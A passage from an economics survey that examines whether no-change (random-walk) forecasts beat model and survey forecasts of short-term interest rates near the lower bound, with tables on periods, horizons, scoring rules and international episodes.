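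This deterioration probably came more from the turbulent months of the crisis than from the years at the bound. Once bill yields had settled near zero, the random walk's errors were tiny, so a model with errors twice as large would have added little to a total that includes the errors from the rate cuts of 2001 and 2008. At one year, the ratio stayed fairly stable. After the crisis, the density forecasts improved relative to the random walk at one month but deteriorated at one year.

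### Economic theory against the Minnesota prior

Renzetti (2023), in *Theory coherent shrinkage of Time-Varying Parameters in VARs*, also builds a prior from artificial data, but takes the data from a small New Keynesian model of the whole economy. That model has one equation for spending, one for inflation and a policy rule for the central bank. The VAR contains output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. Its coefficients can change every quarter, which lets it adapt to a changing economy but makes it easy to overfit. The prior therefore pulls the coefficients towards the values that the New Keynesian model implies. Renzetti estimates from the observed data how quickly the coefficients change and how strongly the theory constrains them.

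In forecasts from 1985 to 2019, the theory was useful for the rest of the economy. Compared with a VAR that had constant coefficients and a Minnesota prior, it lowered the CRPS for inflation by 7 to 17 percent and for output growth by 3 to 6 percent. For the funds rate, it made the forecasts worse:

| Model | CRPS, one quarter | CRPS, two quarters | CRPS, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant coefficients, Minnesota prior | 0.094 | 0.171 | 0.323 |
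| Constant coefficients, flat prior | 0.095 | 0.178 | 0.339 |
| Changing coefficients, no theory | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.385 |
| Changing coefficients with theory | 0.131 | 0.210 | 0.359 |

The theory-based model scored 40 percent worse than the Minnesota VAR one quarter ahead and 11 percent worse one year ahead. Its point forecasts were also less accurate at every horizon. Renzetti notes that Del Negro and Schorfheide obtained a similar result in 2004 with the same theory and constant coefficients.

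The policy rule is a plausible cause. The New Keynesian model in this exercise has no lower bound, and its interest rate returns to a fixed normal level, so its forecasts can drift towards an old average, as those of a simple autoregression do. Renzetti uses a larger model with a bound and forward guidance only in a separate analysis of how shocks affect the economy. Changing shock variances lowered the theory-based model's one-quarter CRPS to 0.100, still worse than the Minnesota VAR's, and made its one-year score slightly worse.

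The VAR with the Minnesota prior forecast best, but the prior itself contributed little. It lowered the CRPS by 2 to 5 percent compared with a flat prior, which adds almost no information, and the two priors gave almost equally accurate point forecasts one quarter ahead. Most of the Minnesota VAR's lead over the theory-based model therefore came from keeping its coefficients constant and not using a misleading theory, rather than from shrinking towards a random walk. Renzetti doesn't score the random walk itself, so these results don't show whether it would have beaten all four models.

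### New comparisons with Treasury yields

Two studies from 2026 compare machine-learning forecasts of Treasury yields with the random walk. Both use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can capture relationships that a linear VAR misses. *Yield Curve Prediction with Machine Learning* (Kang, 2026) evaluates forecasts from 2015 to 2025, which includes the Fed's second stay at the bound and the rapid rise in rates that followed. Its models beat the random walk mainly for short maturities and for the difference between long and short yields, and their advantage was smaller at longer horizons.

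Economic data were part of the reason. In a random forest that forecast each yield separately, adding a large set of macroeconomic series reduced the one-year forecast error for the three-month yield by 13 percent. This agrees with Bauer and Rudebusch's finding that unemployment and inflation help predict short rates, though they studied a very different period.

*Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* reports almost the opposite pattern across maturities. Its random forest was more accurate than the random walk at maturities of two years and longer, and the difference was significant from four years. At one year and below, the two did not differ significantly. The two studies use different models and data, so the conflict doesn't show which one is right, but it suggests that an advantage over the random walk at short maturities is not robust.

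Kang also used the forecasts to simulate bond trades, and the random walk did poorly despite its small errors. A forecast of no change never gives a signal to buy or sell, so the simulated investor who relied on it held bonds all the time. Such a forecast is similarly unhelpful for predicting when rates will leave the bound.

### The ratios side by side

The table shows the ratios of forecast errors to those of the random walk for short-term rates. A ratio below one means that the forecast was more accurate than predicting no change. The table includes Christensen and Rudebusch's shadow-rate model from the previous section. RMSE stands for root mean squared error.

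| Forecast | Rate | Period | Score | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend-and-cycle model | 3-month bill | 2009–2017 | RMSE | – | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 6.25 |
| Trend-and-cycle model | 3-month bill | 2009–2017 | MAE | – | 0.61 | 0.80 | 3.45 | 16.7 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3-month bill | 2009–2017 | RMSE | – | 0.21 | 0.60 | 2.03 | – |
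| VAR, no-arbitrage prior | 1-month yield | 1995–2018 | RMSE | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | – |
| VAR, no-arbitrage prior | 3-month yield | 1995–2018 | RMSE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| VAR, Minnesota prior | 1-month yield | 1995–2018 | RMSE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | – |
| VAR, Minnesota prior | 3-month yield | 1995–2018 | RMSE | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 | – |
| Christensen and Rudebusch's shadow-rate model | Fed's target | 1995–2008 | RMSE | – | – | 0.74 | 0.83 | – |
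| Christensen and Rudebusch's shadow-rate model | Fed's target | At the bound, to 2012 | RMSE | – | – | No ratio | No ratio | – |

The ratios in the table depend as much on how far rates moved as on the quality of the models. The last row is an extreme case, with no ratios because the random walk's error was zero. The random walk's one-year error was 0.13 points in Johannsen and Mertens's sample, but 1.25 points for the one-month yield from 1995 to 2018. The VAR with the no-arbitrage prior therefore has a better ratio than the trend-and-cycle model (0.91 against 1.56), even though its error was more than five times as large (1.14 points against 0.21).

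Multiplying ratios from different papers is not a reliable way to fill in Huber and Marcellino's missing row. In 2025, their three-variable coarsened VAR had a one-month error 43 percent lower than that of an ordinary VAR with a Minnesota prior. The Minnesota VAR in the table had an error 6 percent lower than the random walk's for the one-month yield. Multiplying 0.57 by 0.94 gives 0.54, which would make the coarsened VAR's error 46 percent lower than the random walk's.

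But that calculation treats two very different VARs as the same model. Huber and Marcellino's ordinary VAR has three macroeconomic series, constant shock variances and no lower bound, while the VAR in the table has nine yields, changing variances and a lower bound. If their ordinary VAR's error were more than about 1.7 times the random walk's, their coarsened VAR would forecast less accurately than the random walk despite its large improvement on the ordinary VAR.

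Multiplying error ratios from two comparisons can mislead even when both are in the same paper. Johannsen and Mertens used quarterly average rates for the comparison with the random walk but quarter-end yields for the comparison with Wu and Xia. Their model's one-quarter error is 0.04 points on the first set of data and 0.18 on the second. At two years, multiplying the ratios would put Wu and Xia's error at 5.9 times the random walk's, while dividing one error by the other gives 3.7. Neither figure is reliable, because the two forecasts were scored on different data. The survey's ratios in the table also combine two comparisons, but Johannsen and Mertens used the same bill rate and dates for both.

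## How the verdict depends on period, horizon and score

The random walk's lead at horizons of a year or more came from samples in which rates hardly moved, so it may reflect the years tested rather than the method. A no-change forecast has no parameters, so anyone can check this by calculating its errors for other years from the published rate.

### Three stretches of US data

The following mean absolute errors for the no-change forecast, in percentage points, are based on the monthly averages in FRED's *Federal Funds Effective Rate*. For each period, the month of the forecast and the month it predicts both fall within the dates shown.

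| Stretch | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Number of 12-month forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the bound, January 2009–December 2014 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Slow rise, November 2015–December 2018 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 26 |
| Fast rise, February 2022–August 2023 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 4.01 | 7 |

All three rows use the same method, but the one-year error is about seventy times as large in the last row as in the first. Between 2009 and 2014, the largest one-year miss was 0.12 percentage points. The rate averaged 0.08 percent in February 2022 and 4.57 percent a year later, a miss of 4.49 percentage points.

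The no-change forecast can also be very accurate when rates are high. The funds rate averaged 5.33 percent in both August 2023 and August 2024, so a one-year forecast of no change was exactly right at the highest rates in more than twenty years. The same forecast made in August 2022 was 3 points too low, and the one made in August 2024 was 1 point too high. It also did badly as the rate fell to the bound, from 4.24 percent in December 2007 to 0.16 percent in December 2008.

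The verdict therefore depends on whether the central bank is holding its rate, which it can do at any level. The bound makes long pauses more likely, because the rate can't fall much further and the economy may have to recover considerably before the central bank raises it. But pauses at zero also end, and the no-change forecast can't predict when.

### Choosing forecasts by how they turned out

The row for 2009 to 2014 has a selection bias in favor of no change, because it includes only forecasts that came due while the rate was still at the bound. That leaves out every forecast that turned out wrong because of lift-off, so no rival could have done much better than no change. Two tests from earlier sections have the same problem, since all of Bauer and Rudebusch's forecasts and Christensen and Rudebusch's forecasts at the bound came due before lift-off. The row for 2022 and 2023 has the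 opposite bias, since it covers only months when we now know the Fed was raising rates quickly.

A fairer test would select forecasts using only what forecasters could see when they made them. The monthly average rate stayed between 0.05 and 0.22 percent from January 2009 to November 2015 and again from April 2020 to February 2022. One-year forecasts made monthly in those periods would total 106. The table includes all of them, regardless of where the rate went afterward.

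| Forecasts made in | Number | Lift-off within the year? | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2009–November 2014 | 71 | No | 0.05 |
| December 2014–November 2015 | 12 | Yes | 0.25 |
| April 2020–February 2021 | 11 | No | 0.01 |
| March 2021–February 2022 | 12 | Yes | 2.33 |

The forecasts in the last two rows started from nearly the same rate, so the difference between them could not have been predicted from past rates. The average error over all 106 forecasts is 0.33 points, but the last twelve account for 80 percent of the total absolute error and 99 percent of the total squared error.

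A crude rival forecast illustrates how much this can affect a comparison. It always predicts a rise of half a percentage point over the next year, an arbitrary figure, and uses no information about the economy.

| Forecasts made in | No change, mean absolute error | Half-point rise, mean absolute error | No change, RMSE | Half-point rise, RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2015 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
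| 2020–2022 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 1.75 |
| Both periods | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

In the earlier period, the no-change forecast has much lower absolute error and RMSE than its rival, a forecast of a half-point rise that doesn't come from a model. In the later period, the two have about the same absolute error, but the half-point forecast has a 13 percent lower RMSE. With the periods combined, the no-change forecast has about half the absolute error of its rival but a slightly higher RMSE. An economist could therefore report a clear win for the random walk, a tie or a defeat, depending on the years and the score.

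Most published tests at the bound end too early to include the 2022 rise in rates. Carriero and colleagues showed that shadow-rate models beat a linear VAR on forecasts made up to 2017, when rates had risen only slowly from the bound. Huber and Marcellino's 2025 evaluation runs to the end of 2023 but does not compare its models with a random walk.

### Two lift-offs

The 106 one-year forecasts provide less evidence than 106 independent forecasts would, because they overlap. Two forecasts made a month apart share eleven of their twelve months, so if one is wrong the other usually is too. Only nine of the 106 can be chosen without any overlap.

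Even nine overstates the number of independent trials. The forecasts from 2009 to 2015 were mostly right for a single reason: the recovery from the financial crisis was slow and the Fed waited. A forecaster who expected this in 2009 and kept expecting it would have been right dozens of times because of one good judgement. Weekly data would add more forecasts but not a third lift-off. Economists who built their models after 2015 also knew how long the first stay at the lower bound had lasted.

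Two episodes give only a very rough estimate of the chance of lift-off. The Fed's target was at the bound for 84 months the first time and 24 months the second. If the chance of lift-off was the same in every month, two lift-offs in 108 months imply a chance of about 1.9 percent a month, or 20 percent a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly figure runs from about 3 to 46 percent, so a forecast of no change over the next year could be right anywhere from about 97 to 54 percent of the time.

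The speed of the rise is just as uncertain. The funds rate rose by 0.29 points in the year after November 2015 and by 4.49 points, about fifteen times as much, in the year after February 2022. The usual tests of forecast accuracy can allow for overlapping forecasts, but they rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the sample, which is hard to judge from two such different lift-offs.

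### What changes with the horizon

The next table shows the error of the no-change forecast made just before each lift-off. It also shows how many forecasts at each horizon had a lift-off between the month they were made and the month they predicted.

| Months ahead | Miss from November 2015 | Miss from February 2022 | Forecasts spanning a lift-off, out of 106 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2 |
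| 3 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 4.49 | 24 |
| 24 | 1.04 | 5.25 | 47 |

At a one-month horizon, knowing about lift-off in advance adds almost nothing to forecast accuracy. A forecaster who knew both lift-off dates would have avoided a miss of 0.12 points in each of two months out of 106, an average of 0.002 points per forecast. The rate's ordinary month-to-month movement was larger, about 0.01 points between 2009 and 2014. Any model whose forecasts fluctuate by even a few hundredths of a point would lose more accuracy from those fluctuations than it could gain by predicting lift-off.

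Johannsen and Mertens found that their model beat the random walk up to three quarters ahead, but only by a few hundredths of a point. They forecast the Treasury bill rate, which moves more than the policy rate does. A gain that small could easily reverse with another rate or other years.

At two years, almost half of the forecasts span a lift-off and the misses exceed a point, so information about its timing can improve forecasts considerably. But bad information can increase the error about as much as good information reduces it. For example, a forecast in November 2013, when the rate was 0.08 percent, that it would be 1 point higher in two years would have been wrong by 0.96 points, against 0.04 for no change. The same forecast made in November 2015, when the rate was 0.12 percent, would have been wrong by 0.04 points, against 1.04 for no change. The value of such a forecast depends on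 whether the forecaster had a good reason to expect a rise by then, and the surveys and market prices that should have supplied one often predicted lift-off too early.

Forecasters had much better information in early 2022, because inflation had surged and the Fed had said it would soon raise rates. Even predicting a rise of only 1 point over the year from February would have reduced the error from 4.49 to 3.49 points.

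### Mean and median near the floor

Suppose the rate has an 80 percent chance of still being 0.1 percent in a year and a 20 percent chance of being 1.1 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, which is also the no-change forecast and the most likely outcome. The mean is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1, or 0.3 percent, which is not one of the two possible outcomes.

If an interest rate of 0.1 percent has a four-in-five chance of staying there and a one-in-five chance of rising to 1.1 percent, its expected value is 0.3 percent. The no-change forecast of 0.1 percent has a lower expected absolute error than the mean forecast of 0.3 percent (0.20 against 0.32), but a higher expected squared error (0.20 against 0.16).

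This holds beyond the example. If the rate rises by $d$ points with probability $p$ and otherwise stays put, the expected errors are

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $p\,d$ | $p\,d^2$ |
| Mean | $2p(1-p)\,d$ | $p(1-p)\,d^2$ |

The no-change forecast has a smaller expected absolute error than the mean as long as the chance of a rise is below one half, however large the rise might be. The mean always has the smaller expected squared error. Two forecasters who agree about the economy may therefore publish different forecasts. One judged on absolute error should keep predicting no change until lift-off is more likely than not, while one judged on squared error should raise the forecast as soon as lift-off becomes possible.

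Bauer and Rudebusch make this argument for bond-yield models. A rate near the floor can rise much further than it can fall, which pulls the mean above the median. They therefore used median forecasts and scored them by absolute error. This pairing is consistent, but it suits forecasts of a rate that stays at zero. They also tracked the gap between the mean and the most likely path, which they called the "ZLB wedge". Measured on the ten-year yield, it widened substantially between 2009 and 2012 and gradually narrowed over the next two years as the economy improved.

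The choice of score doesn't remove the selection problem. In a year without a rise, the mean forecast of 0.3 percent has a squared error of 0.04 and the no-change forecast has none. The mean has the lower average squared error only if more than one forecast in ten spans a rise. If the chance of a rise is 20 percent a year, six independent years have a 26 percent chance of containing none, so a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would lose to the random walk on both scores in about a quarter of six-year tests.

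Diercks, Tanaka and Cordova (2025), in *Asymmetric Monetary Policy Expectations*, found the same asymmetry in forecasters' beliefs. They used the New York Fed's survey of primary dealers, which asks each dealer to assign probabilities to ranges of the future funds rate. They averaged these distributions across dealers and compared the mean with the mode, the most likely outcome, mainly at a one-year horizon. From 2011 to 2014 and in 2020 and 2021, the mean was above the mode, as the argument about the floor implies.

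After the 2015 lift-off, the mean fell below the mode and generally stayed there until 2019, because dealers saw some risk of a recession that would send the rate back down. Diercks and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a model where a central bank close to the bound has little room to cut, which makes bad outcomes worse. A forecaster who had learned at the bound to put the mean above the most likely path would have needed to put it below that path once the rate had risen a little.

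They also found that the average forecast in the Blue Chip Survey, a widely used poll of private forecasters, follows the dealers' mode much more closely than their mean. For the funds rate a year ahead, the dealers' mean had a lower mean squared error than the Blue Chip forecast, as theory predicts. Some of a survey's poor record against a random walk may therefore arise because its respondents forecast the most likely outcome, while squared error is suited to forecasts of the mean.

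### A good centre with a bad spread

A random-walk forecast usually comes with a symmetric error band. In the same example, the no-change forecast has a root mean squared error of 0.45 points, so a forecaster might draw a normal curve around 0.1 percent with that standard deviation. The centre is the best possible forecast by absolute error. But the curve puts 41 percent of the probability below zero, although the rate is never negative, and its 95 percent band runs from −0.78 to 0.98 percent. That band excludes a rate of 1.1 percent, which occurs one time in five.

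The table compares this forecast with some alternatives. When a forecast is a distribution, the absolute error uses its median and the squared error uses its mean. A lower CRPS is better.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% with certainty | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3% with certainty | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Bell curve around 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
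| The same curve, with everything below 0.1% moved up to 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 80% on 0.1%, 20% on 1.1% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The symmetric band makes the forecast worse than having no band, with a CRPS of 0.23 against 0.20. Moving the probability below the floor up to the floor lowers the CRPS to 0.18, close to the 0.16 of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It also raises the mean to 0.28 percent, which improves the squared error. Most of the symmetric band's excess error therefore comes from the half of the curve below the floor, and a forecaster can correct it without a richer model of the economy.

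Four of the five forecasts, however, have the same absolute error. A test that reports only absolute error can't distinguish a random walk with an absurd band from a forecast with the right probabilities. Huber and Marcellino's 2025 results may be an example, since their density forecasts of the funds rate improved appreciably during the bound years in only one of three models.

The asymmetry can also affect inflation. In a model by Mertens and Williams, the bound cuts off the distribution of interest rates from below and prevents the central bank from stabilising inflation after some shocks. When the economy otherwise stays near the inflation target, this skews the distribution of inflation towards low values. A VAR with symmetric shocks would then misstate the risks to inflation as well.

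### Japan, the euro area and Switzerland

Other countries provide more episodes at the lower bound, but these episodes are not all independent. Japan's is the longest. Ikeda and colleagues say it reached the bound during the financial crisis of 1997–98. The Bank of Japan raised its rate to 0.25 percent in 2000 and to 0.50 percent by early 2007, but it reversed both increases and didn't raise rates again until March 2024. A one-year forecast of no change was therefore never wrong by more than about half a point between 1999 and 2023.

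A test on Japanese data alone would favour the random walk even more strongly than one on US data up to 2015. Bauer and Rudebusch cite work by Don Kim and Kenneth Singleton, who found that shadow-rate models outperformed other yield-curve models on Japanese data. But standard yield-curve models can't account for a short rate that stays near zero for many years, so they are easier to beat than a forecast of no change.

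Japan's experience can also mislead forecasters in other countries. An American forecaster who took Japan as a guide in 2010 would have correctly expected a long stay at the bound, but the same reasoning in 2021 would have led to one of the largest errors on record.

In the euro area and Switzerland, the verdict also depends on where a model places the floor, because the floor turned out to be lower than forecasters had assumed. The European Central Bank's deposit rate was zero from July 2012 to June 2014. A model with a hard floor at zero would have allowed the rate only to stay there or rise, but the bank then cut it in steps to −0.50 percent. The random walk's symmetric band was the better density forecast here because it gave negative rates some probability.

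The Swiss National Bank kept its rate at −0.75 percent from January 2015 to June 2022, so a no-change forecast was exactly right for more than seven years. A forecaster who assumed a floor at zero would have called that level impossible. The rate then rose to 1.50 percent by the end of May 2023, so a no-change forecast made a year earlier was wrong by 2.25 percentage points. A one-year no-change forecast of the European Central Bank's deposit rate, made at the end of June 2022, was wrong by 4 points.

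These misses have much the same cause as the American one. The Federal Reserve, the Swiss National Bank and the European Central Bank all began raising rates between March and July 2022, during the same worldwide surge in inflation, so the misses together count for little more than one trial. Japan adds more information than another country that raised rates in 2022 would, because the Bank of Japan waited until 2024.

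By late 2026, the US rate was rising again. The data vendor Equibles lists monthly averages of 3.63 percent for August and 3.88 percent for October in *Federal Funds Effective Rate (FEDFUNDS)*, so a forecast of no change was a quarter of a point too low after only two months. Swissinfo's *Swiss interest rate remains at 0%* (2026) reports that the Swiss National Bank cut its policy rate to 0 percent in June 2025 and was still holding it there in September 2026, with inflation under control. Le News' *Swiss central bank maintains world’s lowest rate* (2026) calls this the lowest policy rate in the world, which means that neither the European Central Bank nor the Bank of Japan still has a negative rate.

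A no-change forecast for Switzerland made in June 2025 was exactly right for September 2026, but its error band is harder to judge than the band around an American forecast would be at the same rate. The Swiss National Bank has gone to −0.75 percent before and could do so again, so a forecaster can't just cut the distribution off at zero. A roughly symmetric band is therefore easier to defend for the Swiss rate than it was for the federal funds rate in 2012.
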